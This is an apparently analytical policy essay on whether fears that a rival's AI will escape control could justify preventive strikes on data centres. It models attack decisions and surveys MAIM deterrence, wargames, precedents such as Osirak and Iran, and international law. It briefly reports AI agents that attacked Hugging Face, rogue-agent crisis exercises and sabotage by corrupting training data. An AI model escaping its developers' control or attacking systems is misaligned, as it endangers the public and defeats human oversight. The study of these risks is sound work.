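| Domination as bad as extinction (D = 100) | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Rival more likely to succeed (A = 0.6) | 7.2 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 16.9 |
| Attack less effective (s = 0.2) | 3.2 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 7.5 |

The third row supports Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on power. A leader with the first set of beliefs who puts u at 0.3 would not attack. Doubling u to 0.6 would not change that decision, but keeping u at 0.3 and raising A from 0.4 to 0.6 would. A leader's belief about what AI can do may therefore matter more than the belief that it will escape.

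In practice, the two beliefs tend to occur together. Anyone who wants to convince a minister that a rival's AI may escape has to explain why that would matter, and therefore how capable the AI will be. The 2026 warnings about AI systems that design their successors support both beliefs, because self-improvement would make AI more powerful and harder to supervise. If a briefing raised both A and u to 0.6, the left side would nearly double, from 7.0 to 13.7. Fear of the rival losing control would then be only part of the reason for an attack.

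A warning that a rival may lose control of its AI can also make an attack less attractive. If people eventually contain the AI, most of the damage might fall on the country that built it. Suppose a leader rates the harm to their own country at 100 from domination (D = 100) but only 20 from an escape. At u = 0 the left side is 12 and attack is worthwhile. Once u passes about 0.21, attack is no longer worthwhile, because the rival would probably ruin its own project without being attacked. A warning strengthens the case for attack only if the leader thinks an uncontrolled AI would be worse for their country than a controlled one in the rival's hands. Saying that "the rival may lose control" does not establish this unless the speaker also explains how bad the escape would be.

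The expected loss from attacking, C, limits how much a warning can change the decision. Suppose C consists of 2 for the operation itself and 8 for a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear war in which the country would lose 80. If the chance of nuclear war doubled, C would rise to 18. With the first set of beliefs, the left side cannot exceed 12 even if the leader is certain that the AI would be uncontrolled, so no warning could make the attack worthwhile. Yudkowsky reaches the opposite conclusion because he thinks A and u are both close to 1 and expects an enforced ban to remove most of the danger.

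Real leaders would not know any of these values, and uncertainty could make them more or less willing to attack. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract posted in Argentina as RAND's, argues that uncertainty about AGI might make preventive pressure especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. The model covers only the first case, in which leaders act on a best guess. A leader unwilling to start a war on a guess would need more reason to attack than the model's inequality provides.

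### How much danger an attack would remove

Under the first set of beliefs, an attack that removes less than a quarter of the danger is not worthwhile, however sure the leader is that the rival will lose control. Leaders should therefore scrutinize s as closely as the warning, and there is good reason to expect s to be low.

A rival can rebuild after an attack. Suppose its computing capacity doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90% of it but leaves the chip factories working. In the following year the rival would add as much capacity as it had before the attack. It would then have 110% of its old capacity instead of the 200% it had expected, which puts it about ten months behind schedule. A year later it would have 310% instead of 400%, and the delay would have shrunk to between four and five months. These figures assume an uninterrupted supply of chips. An attacker could target the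 supply instead, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. But some of the most important factories are in third countries, especially Taiwan, so attacking them would bring more governments into the war and raise C as well as s.

The rival's engineers would still have their knowledge after the bombing and could concentrate their remaining chips on their most important project. Their government, having just been attacked, would probably give them its full support.

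Even a long delay helps only if somebody uses the time well, and the best use depends on what the leader fears. A leader who fears domination can use two years to catch up. Catching up doesn't help a leader who fears that AI will escape control, unless researchers learn to control superintelligence in the meantime, because the attacker's own project may now be the first to escape. The same attack could therefore remove 30% of the danger from a controlled AI but only 10% of the danger from an uncontrolled one. With L at 100 and D at 40, the left side would become 0.4 × [10u + 12(1 − u)], which falls as u rises and would never exceed 4.8, well below 10. On these assumptions, the more firmly a leader believed the warning, the weaker the case for attack would be.

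### Whether a government could see what it was attacking

An attacker also has to hit the right project at the right time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments can't watch one another's AI development well enough to do this. He likes the idea of MAIM, but he thinks it depends on information that neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to have.

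Satellites and trade records can reveal a rival's chips and data centres, but progress may come from better algorithms or more efficient use of data, which are harder to see. Arnold gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent much less than its American competitors, and the model seems to have surprised senior officials in Washington. He adds that a breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence service can interpret it, and that there are many laboratories to watch. Beijing may be able to see its rival's progress more clearly than Washington can, because American companies have been careless about security and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate. Spying could also cause trouble itself, because an agent measuring a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its secrets.

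Two kinds of error follow. The United States might notice China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is racing for superintelligence, and sabotage what was really a national cloud-computing service. Or it might miss a new model design and learn of it too late. Missing a real threat looks like the worse mistake, so each side has an incentive to act early and knows that the other does too. Arnold describes a spiral in which a government attacks because it expects that its own progress will soon provoke an attack. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps raises a related worry that a long, ambiguous period before AGI will increase the risk of miscalculation.

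In the model, misidentification reduces s. If the chance that the attacker has picked the wrong project is one in five, s falls from 0.3 to 0.24. With the first set of beliefs, the attack is then no longer worthwhile at any value of u.

Arnold is mostly concerned with how far a rival has got, but it is even harder to observe whether the rival can control what it is building. A data centre looks the same from above whether or not the system inside obeys its developers. The evidence would be in test results, internal arguments among engineers and incidents that the company may not have understood. OpenAI had complete access to its own systems and still took about a week to conclude that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a better assessment with much less access. It would probably estimate u from general arguments about AI, which apply equally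 to its own country's laboratories.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to Arnold and other critics in the same magazine, which Hendrycks edits. They mainly argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think rational states would inevitably escalate without cooperative measures, which they say MAIM offers, including means of verification and continuing talks about which activities are unacceptable. Inspecting a rival's data centres, for example, would let a government check what the rival is doing instead of guessing.

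They also defend MAIM's red line, which it draws at fully autonomous AI research, or what they call an intelligence recursion. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They see it as a plausible path both to domination and to losing control, because people would supervise the machines very little at that stage. They answer critics who want a sharper line by arguing that vague threats can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested that threat.

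Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the problem exists without MAIM. But a doctrine of sabotage gives officials a way to act on what they think they see, so a misreading that might otherwise have caused only worry could lead to an attack. The red line also seems less clear than they suggest. A company that lets its models do slightly more of its research each month might reach full autonomy without any event that a foreign government could identify as the crossing. Verification is the best part of their reply. It would lower the risk of war even if nobody were threatening sabotage, although Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would accept inspectors without some pressure.

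The two proposals conflict over how to build data centres. Burdette and Demelash want them harder to attack, so that attacking them is not worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja would rather governments avoided drastic hardening, because a threat of sabotage deters only if sabotage would work. In the model, the RAND proposal lowers s and MAIM keeps it high. Each makes sense under its own assumptions. If a government's leaders are calm and its intelligence is good, vulnerability on both sides may restrain them. If they might panic, they are safer when an attack would achieve less, and warnings about extinction might make them panic.

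A third option is to reduce D. Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever an adversary does with advanced AI, without trying to win the race or slow it. A government that expected to survive a rival's superintelligence would have less reason to attack a project that stays under control. Resilience might also help against a bounded loss of control but would do little against a strict one. The remaining case for attack would therefore depend more on u.

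### Delaney's three premises

The model takes the view of the attacker. Oscar Delaney, in his analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also asks what the other side would do. He breaks MAIM's prediction into three premises, each conditional on those before it, and gives his own confidence in each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
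2. China will then take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States will then back down instead of risking a third world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25% that threats or acts of sabotage substantially slow AI development. He casts China as the saboteur because the United States leads in AI, but notes that the roles could be reversed. He also notes that Russia may have a stronger motive than China because Russia can't otherwise compete.

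This is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that war is unlikely, because most of the attacks Delaney has in mind fall short of war. His list begins with cyberattacks and sabotage that nobody can trace, such as hiring American criminals to cut cables. It then moves through assassinations of leading researchers and missile strikes to nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across the United States. He thinks attacks become much less likely as they escalate. Cyberattacks between great powers are already normal, whereas a strike on a civilian data centre would be unprecedented between nuclear powers.

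Delaney uses loss of control to support the first premise. He observes that if the United States failed to control its superintelligence, the AI could disempower both countries, which would be no better for China than American domination. But this is only one of several reasons he gives for the premise, and even complete certainty about the premise would raise the product only from 25% to 36%. China could believe that the United States might lose control and still not attack, because it feared American retaliation or expected to copy American advances quickly enough to stay safe.

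The warning might give more support to the third premise. An American president would find it humiliating to abandon a project under Chinese pressure. Delaney suggests the government could say it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns, which would be easier to believe if officials had been voicing them for some time. He also thinks a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably accept limits on its own AI, which would make the concession easier still. Belief in loss of control could therefore make a crisis easier to end, even if it had helped cause the crisis.

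Delaney separates what states will do from what they should do, and the loss-of-control warning has its strongest effect on the second question. He compares a nuclear war caused by sabotage, a negotiated slowdown caused by sabotage, and an American race to superintelligence without interference. He describes two possible conclusions without choosing between them. Someone who thinks researchers almost certainly cannot learn to control superintelligence without a long pause could conclude that forcing a slowdown is imperative, "even if this involves some kinetic strikes and escalation risk". Someone who thinks a nuclear winter would be bad enough and likely enough would conclude that avoiding escalation comes first.

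### Attack compared with a halt

So far the leader could only attack or do nothing. Suppose there is a third option, a halt in which both countries stop developing superintelligence and each checks that the other has stopped. Let v be the share of the danger from the rival that the halt removes, and K the loss it imposes.

With the first set of beliefs and u at 0.8, the total danger from the rival is 0.4 × (80 + 8), or 35.2. An attack removes 30% of that, or 10.56, but costs 10, so the net gain is only 0.56. If the halt costs 6, it is better than the attack when 35.2v − 6 exceeds 0.56, which requires v to be above about 0.19. A halt that would remove 80% of the danger if the rival accepted it, but has only a one-in-four chance of being accepted, has a v of 0.2 and is still slightly better than the attack.

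The halt has another advantage that this sum leaves out. An attack does nothing about the attacker's own project. If that project also has a 40% chance of producing superintelligence, and an 80% chance of then losing control of it, it adds a danger of 0.4 × 0.8 × 100, or 32, which remains after the rival's data centres have burned. A leader might reply that their own engineers are more careful, and they may be. But neither country has shown that it can control a superintelligence, and an attacker that carries on at full speed might well raise its own chance of disaster. Counting both projects, the halt beats the attack once v passes about 0.10. (Adding the two dangers overstates the total a little, since the same people can't die twice.)

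These sums overstate the case for a halt if K is larger than 6. K has to include everything the leader gives up by stopping, and a leader who expects to win the race and keep control will think that is a lot. At K = 20, the halt would have to remove about 31% of the combined danger to be a better choice than the attack. So belief in a rival's loss of control favours a halt most clearly when the leader believes the same about their own country. A leader who thinks only foreigners lose control of AI will see no danger in their own project and much to lose by stopping it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of game models for RAND, likewise finds that adding shared risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

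A halt takes months or years to negotiate, so a leader who thinks the rival is weeks away from superintelligence will not see it as an option. A warning that leaves time for talks is therefore much safer than the same warning delivered as an emergency.

### Crisis games

Governments have not yet faced this decision, so the nearest thing to evidence about how officials would behave comes from games in which people play those officials.

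Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which teams typically play the American and Chinese governments and leading companies. Its developers reported that governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and that this concern had been rising over time. The players who attacked were trying to avoid being left behind (D in the model). The game therefore shows that ordinary players will consider an attack, but not that a warning about loss of control would make them more likely to choose one.

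In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play the Principals Committee of the American National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the President in a crisis, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Rich Girven of RAND describes the exercises as two-hour sessions aimed at preparedness rather than prediction. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reports that in the exercise called "Two Moonshots", participants who believed that the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits the third row of the table and Burdette and Demelash's list of dangerous beliefs. However, the participants brought this belief with them, and people who hold it may be more hawkish in general.

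*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of "Robot Insurgency", the exercise closest to a loss of control. The committee had to respond to an attack by rogue AI agents, and its response depended heavily on who or what it held responsible. This is worrying because officials in a real crisis may at first be unable to tell a runaway system from a foreign operation. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had belonged to a Chinese company and had attacked an American power station instead, US officials might have settled on the wrong explanation before the company worked out what had happened.

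The players in "Robot Insurgency" faced AI that had already escaped. They did not have to decide whether to attack a foreign laboratory because it might lose control later, a decision they would have to make based on intelligence reports, before any damage had occurred.

These games support only modest conclusions. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame in which AI systems played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They caution that such studies often have few runs and too many uncontrolled variables, and that players tend to prefer doing something to doing nothing. That preference is a particular problem here because inaction is one of the options under study, and waiting makes for a dull game. A better test would give matched groups the same intelligence about a rival's project, including how powerful the AI was likely to be and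 how hard it would be to destroy, but tell only one group that the rival's engineers doubted they could shut the AI down.

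## How earlier preventive attacks were justified in politics and in law

Real leaders have faced a similar choice over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Some held back, but others attacked and had to justify this to the people whose consent they needed, and to other governments in terms of international law. Their arguments are the nearest precedents for justifying an attack on a rival's AI project.

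### Iraq and the gap between threat and force

The American and British governments made their public case for invading Iraq over about seven months. Tony Blair called the threat "serious and current" in his foreword to a September 2002 dossier, which claimed that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. In October, George W. Bush warned that final proof of an Iraqi bomb might come as a mushroom cloud. His Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons to the Security Council in February 2003, and the invasion began in March.

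They had several audiences to convince, and the results differed.

| Audience | Did it accept that Iraq was a threat? | Did it accept an invasion? |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Yes | Yes, in October 2002, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate |
| UN Security Council | Yes, unanimously, in November 2002 | No; the sponsors of a further resolution withdrew it in March for lack of support |
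| House of Commons | Mostly | Yes, on 18 March 2003, by 412 votes to 149 |
| British public | Mostly | Not without a Security Council vote, though support rose once the fighting began |
| German government | Not as a reason for war | No |

Roe deals with this gap in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, a 2008 study of the British decision, by dividing securitization into two stages. An audience must first agree that something is a security problem and then agree to a particular response. The general public can help with the first stage, but in Britain only Parliament could give Blair the mandate he wanted for the second. On the day of the vote, 217 members of Parliament backed an amendment saying that the case for war had not yet been established. Many of them thought Saddam Hussein was dangerous but wanted to give UN inspectors more time. Similarly, a government that accepts the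 warning about runaway AI may still refuse to join an attack.

It is less clear that the speeches produced the war. According to the minutes of a July 2002 meeting, held before the public campaign had properly begun, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service told Blair and his colleagues that Washington now saw military action as inevitable. The campaign seems to have had more influence on who took part. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from Turkish soil, so the troops invaded from the south. Donald Rumsfeld, the US Defense Secretary, said publicly that the United States could manage without Britain.

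The same American campaign also had opposite effects on Britain and Germany. *To Securitize or Not to Securitize* (2024), a conference paper, attributes this to the individual choices of Blair, who adopted the language of threat, and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, who did not. But Schröder also faced an election in September 2002, and opposing the war was popular, so domestic incentives may explain his choice as much as his view of Iraq does.

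UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no revived nuclear programme. Supporters of the war took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. In 2016 a British inquiry concluded that Iraq had posed no imminent threat and that peaceful ways of disarming it had remained. A government that suspected a rival of hiding problems with its AI could reason as the war's supporters did, and then no test result would reassure it.

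### Osirak and the closing window

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, had argued to his cabinet in secret that an Iraqi bomb could bring a second Holocaust. Israeli voters heard of the raid only afterward.

Begin's argument about timing comes closest to the AI case. He said the reactor would soon start up, and that bombing it after that would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. He did not claim that Iraq was about to attack. His deadline was the last chance to bomb the reactor relatively safely, which might have been years before Iraq had a weapon. A leader who feared a runaway AI could set a deadline in the same way, since bombing a data centre achieves little once the system has copied itself elsewhere.

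The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum*, an analysis of later American claims, quotes the American reasoning that there was no evidence Iraq had planned an attack, and that the capacity "to injure or even to destroy another State" could not by itself justify defensive force. This reasoning is a serious obstacle for anyone trying to justify bombing a data centre over capabilities its AI may develop.

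Iraq continued its nuclear program and began to enrich uranium in secret. Inspectors discovered how far the program had advanced only after the 1991 Gulf War.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel again argued that time was running out in June 2025, when it bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed some of its military leaders and scientists. It told the Security Council that this had been the last opportunity to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. But according to American intelligence reports from earlier that year, Iran could turn its uranium into weapon-grade material within days but was at least a year from fitting a warhead to a missile and had not decided to build one. Four days after the first strikes, Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, a remark that Völkerrechtsblog,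 an international law blog, cites alongside Israel's claims.

The United States bombed three of the sites on 22 June. The U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* said that the United States had acted to defend Israel, and it described an "existential threat posed to United States interests in the region". This stretches the word "existential" a long way, because a country can lose influence in a region without ceasing to exist. An administration that used the word this way about AI could call the loss of its technological lead an existential threat without arguing that anyone would die.

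Most of the audiences responded only after the strikes. Donald Trump did not ask Congress for permission, and the Senate later voted 53 to 47 against taking up a bill to bar further hostilities. At the Security Council, only Israel clearly supported him.

Trump announced that the sites had been "obliterated", but other assessments suggested that Iran could recover within months. The attack also deprived the attackers of information. According to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025), inspectors lost access to the damaged sites and could no longer account for about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A strike on an AI project might cause a similar loss of information, because the target's government would be unlikely to let foreign evaluators into its remaining laboratories.

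On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) groups the administration's shifting explanations into protecting Iranian protesters, changing the regime and self-defence. By the end of March, the war had killed nearly 2,000 people, and attempts in both houses of Congress to stop it had narrowly failed. In April, The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran's 'Aggression' Over Decades* reported that the war was unpopular with Americans. A president who controls the armed forces and has a loyal party can evidently start a preventive war before seeking acceptance for it. This weakens the Copenhagen School's claim that leaders must convince an audience before using extraordinary measures, and it favours Floyd's version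 of securitization theory, which does not require an audience's approval.

### China in the 1960s

In the early 1960s China's nuclear programme looked at least as dangerous to Washington as Iraq's and Iran's did later. Chinese and American soldiers had fought in Korea a decade earlier, and Mao Zedong had spoken of nuclear war as something China could survive. John F. Kennedy's administration studied ways to stop the programme, and in July 1963 it sounded out the Soviet government about joint action, without success. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, preferring to let China test a bomb. China did so a month later.

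Johnson's advisers still saw China as an enemy. But a State Department study had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power very little, because the United States could answer any nuclear attack with overwhelming force. It had also warned that an American strike might miss hidden facilities and that China could rebuild any it destroyed. The advisers left open the possibility of bombing the sites if war broke out for some other reason, and they wanted to discuss the matter further with Moscow.

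China became a nuclear power, and the war that some officials had feared did not follow. Of the earlier cases, this one best supports restraint, but its logic applies only partly to AI. Johnson's advisers relied on deterrence, which works on leaders who control their weapons and want to live. An American president might tolerate a Chinese superintelligence that obeys the Chinese government for the same reason. That reason would not apply to a superintelligence that obeys nobody, so a president who believed the warning about loss of control would need a different reason for restraint, such as the harm that would result from an attack or the chance of stopping the project by agreement.

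### When states attack nuclear programmes

A few famous cases may mislead. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, therefore collected all the instances between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked or seriously considered attacking another state's nuclear facilities. They found that states were more likely to do so when

- they had previously fought a violent conflict with the other state;
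- the other state was highly autocratic;
- the two had divergent foreign policy interests.

For violent conflict they estimated a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance. Fox and colleagues re-ran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same result. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show whether the list of cases is right.

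Fuhrmann and Kreps also found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. States accepted serious consequences when they believed a particular country might use its weapons or otherwise turn aggressive. If this applied to AI, there would be less reason to hope that fear of a wider war will restrain governments.

The precedent of earlier preventive attacks probably applies less well to the United States and China. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials, all in countries without nuclear weapons. Iraq could not have destroyed Tel Aviv in response to the Osirak raid, but the most likely targets of an attack on AI belong to states that could destroy their attacker.

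The data also combine decisions to consider an attack with decisions to carry one out. China had all three features in 1964, and the United States considered an attack but did not carry it out. The three features may therefore be better at predicting which programmes governments worry about than which ones they attack. None of the features measures whether the target could keep its weapons safe from accident or theft, which would be the nearest nuclear equivalent of losing control of an AI. Fuhrmann and Kreps also did not study what leaders said in public, so their results fit two explanations equally well: that threat language leads to force, or that leaders act on old enmities and find the language afterwards.

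### Whose programme counts as a threat

In *Identity and Securitization in the Democratic Peace* (2009), Jarrod Hayes compared the language American leaders used in responding to the Indian and Iranian nuclear programmes. They treated Iran as the danger and negotiated a nuclear trade agreement with India, even though India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Iran had no weapons and had joined. Hayes attributes this largely to identity. Americans think of democracies as countries that settle disputes peacefully, so a president would have struggled to persuade them that India threatened their survival but could easily persuade them that Iran did.

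Hayes later extended the argument in a book that contrasts India with China, and the reviewers in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable considered it significant. But India and Iran differ in more than their form of government. India had not held American diplomats hostage, and Washington wanted its help in balancing against China. Interests alone would have led to much the same policies, so it is impossible to tell from two cases whether interests or identity produced them.

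If Hayes is even partly right, officials will judge warnings about an AI laboratory by the country it belongs to. A British laboratory and a Chinese one might run the same risk of losing control of the same kind of system, but American leaders would find it much easier to present the Chinese one as a threat, so only the Chinese government would need to fear an attack.

Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, tested this idea on voters in Britain and the United States. Respondents read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and would have its first bomb within six months, then said whether they would support a strike on its nuclear sites. The researchers randomly varied whether the country was a democracy and other details, such as whether it was an ally. About a third of the British sample and just over half of the American sample supported attacking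 a non-democracy. Support for attacking a democracy was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain and 11 points lower in the United States.

Tomz and Weeks also found that respondents saw a nuclear-armed democracy as less threatening and felt worse about attacking it, and that these two differences accounted for much of the fall in support. Expectations about a strike's losses or chance of success mattered little. Since the bomb was the same in every version, this is good evidence that voters' support for a preventive strike depends on what they believe about the government that has the weapon. It does not show what leaders would do, and the Iran war suggests that they sometimes ignore voters. In similar experiments by other researchers in Brazil and China, approval by the United Nations changed support for force more than the target's form of government did.

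Nobody seems to have published an experiment of this quality about AI. Since 2024, only a few very small ones have appeared, on the forum LessWrong. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, about half of the 42 participants imagined being the American president. They read that a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, that China would soon give it control of the military, and that all their advisers wanted an immediate strike. Of this group, 38% (about eight people) authorized the strike. The group's estimates of the chance that the United States and China would one day cooperate on AI were also 5 to 9 percentage points higher than those of the other participants.

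*Mikko's Shortform* reports a similar scenario tested on 40 Americans. 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorized the strike, and the scenario had no significant effect on attitudes to cooperation. Samples this small can't support firm conclusions. Both scenarios also combine runaway self-improvement with Chinese military power, so we can't tell which of the two led participants to authorize a strike.

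To tell whether people are responding to the rival or to the risk of losing control of AI, researchers could vary the rival's form of government, as Tomz and Weeks did, in the matched-group test suggested for crisis games. If people still favored bombing an autocracy much more than a democracy when neither could control its AI, they would probably be responding to the rival.

### Self-defence before an attack

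The Charter of the United Nations forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also use force just before an attack, although others reject even that.

The usual legal test for striking first comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been supplying rebels in Canada. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River, set the boat on fire and sent it towards the falls. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later insisted that the need for such an act must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". D'Alessandra explains that lawyers now interpret this requirement of imminence either temporally, to mean that an attack is about to arrive, or contextually, to mean that the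 defender has reached the last window of opportunity to avert one. Israel and the United States relied on something like the contextual reading to justify attacking Iran in June 2025, and experts disagreed about whether the facts met even that standard.

The Bush administration had tried to loosen the test long before. Its National Security Strategy of September 2002 proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat to the capabilities and objectives of today's adversaries". It argued that terrorists and rogue states would not mass armies at a border before attacking, so the United States might have to act while the time and place of an attack were still uncertain. Few governments agreed. Britain's Attorney General, Peter Goldsmith, advised Blair in March 2003 that international law allowed a proportionate response to an imminent attack but recognized no right to use force against a danger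 that was not yet imminent. The American and British governments both rested their legal case for the invasion mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions about Iraq.

The idea has since returned in a more cautious form. The U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a memorandum by its legal adviser, defends the second war with Iran as part of an armed conflict that had never ended, and says it does not rely on imminence. But it adds that judgements of imminence should consider how destructive a weapon is, whether a state is developing it in secret and whether there will be a later chance to stop it. In a footnote, it argues that the "last effective opportunity" to prevent a nuclear attack comes before the enemy has the weapon. Just Security calls the memorandum unpersuasive and denies that the United States has ever adopted a theory of preventive self-defence.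 Still, a lawyer could reuse the memorandum's wording with few changes to justify bombing a Chinese data centre.

Self-defence is a response to an armed attack, but no one has sent an AI that escapes its developers' control. Its escape might kill as many people as a war without any state having attacked another. Lawyers did not face this problem with Iran. The nearest doctrine is the right, claimed by the United States and some other governments, to strike an armed group on foreign soil if the host state is unwilling or unable to stop it. Extending that claim to software would be new, and the claim is contested even for armed groups.

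It would also matter a great deal whether the AI had already caused harm. If agents running in a foreign data centre were wrecking power stations and the host government could not shut them down, many lawyers would probably accept some right to destroy the machines. If intelligence officers only reported that an escape was near, the attacker would be predicting both the escape and a later attack by the escaped system. The contextual reading allows a state to act early against an attack it has good reason to expect, but here the attack itself is conjecture. *Caroline* also requires that there be no other choice of means, which would be hard to show if the attacker had never told the rival what it knew.

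Supporters of a worldwide ban have tried to settle the question by treaty. *Article XII*, a clause in If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty against superintelligence, would have the parties recognize that developing superintelligence anywhere threatens all of them, and that self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter "may require pre-emptive actions". This might help between signatories, but it could not take away the rights of a state that refused to sign, and obligations under the Charter prevail over those in any other treaty.

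The ban on threats also complicates deterrence. The International Court of Justice has held that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A government that publicly promised to fire missiles at any rival that came close to superintelligence could therefore violate the UN Charter with the announcement, before it fired anything. Current law covers the attack itself in much more detail than the years of research that lead up to it. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues for a body of law that would apply while states are still developing disruptive military technology.

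### The plea of necessity

An attacker might do better to drop the claim of self-defence and plead necessity, which excuses a state that breaks an obligation in order to escape a disaster. It needs no enemy and no attack. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has drafted the standard rules:

- The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
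- It must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the international community.
- The state must not have helped to bring the situation about.

One of the Commission's examples is the British bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground outside British waters in 1967 and began to leak oil towards the coast of Cornwall. After other measures had failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, and nobody protested. The danger came from an accident, as it would with an escaped AI, and Britain had no dispute with Liberia.

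In the law of necessity, the International Court of Justice has interpreted "imminent" more broadly than *Caroline* does. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, it said that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence would say that it meets this test. Most other people would not, since researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. The Court rejected Hungary's plea of necessity partly because the danger was too uncertain.

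Even if the danger were certain, necessity would probably not excuse an attack. It cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may never set it aside, and D'Alessandra counts the ban on aggression among these. Some scholars think a very limited use of force might fall outside the peremptory part of the ban, but no court has confirmed this. An abandoned wreck at sea is also a very different target from a staffed data centre in another country.

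The last condition would weaken the case of any state that was itself in the AI race. If competition from American companies had pushed Chinese ones to move faster, and Washington had refused to slow down, the United States would have helped create the danger it cited to justify an attack. A country with no advanced AI project of its own could plead necessity more credibly, but it would also be less likely to have the means to attack.

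### Authorization by the Security Council

The Security Council can authorize force without waiting for an armed attack if it finds a threat to international peace, and it has interpreted that phrase broadly. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat, although no state was attacking another. That resolution did not authorize force. The Council could probably make the same finding about an AI near escape.

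Security Council authorization would also answer much of the criticism that an attacker is serving its own interests, because governments outside the race would have seen the evidence and voted on it. Their consent would probably influence voters too, judging by the experiments in Brazil and China. But the Council will not authorize an attack on the United States or China, where most advanced AI is built, because both are permanent members with a veto. It could authorize action against a company in a small state, or against a project that the host government had asked others to stop.

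### Sabotage below the level of force

Because the law permits air strikes in so few circumstances, sabotage may appeal to governments worried about legality as well as those worried about escalation. Its legal status depends mostly on its effects. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. Legal experts who studied cyber operations for a NATO-accredited centre agreed that it was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to count as an armed attack. An operation that disabled a data centre's cooling and destroyed its chips would probably fall into the same class.

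Corrupting training data so that a model learns badly would destroy no equipment and hurt nobody, and most lawyers would not consider it a use of force. It could still be unlawful, because states may not coerce one another in matters that each has a right to decide for itself, and developing AI is presumably one of them. Many governments also regard interference with computers on their territory as a violation of sovereignty, though Britain has denied that sovereignty creates a separate rule for cyberspace.

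A state may sometimes break such rules as a countermeasure to a rival's earlier wrongdoing, provided it uses no force. The saboteur therefore has to identify a legal duty that the rival has breached. States have a general duty to take care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm others, and this might apply to an AI project run with reckless disregard for safety. No treaty defines how much risk is too much. A treaty that limited training would bind its members and also give them a lawful reason to respond without force if another member breached it.

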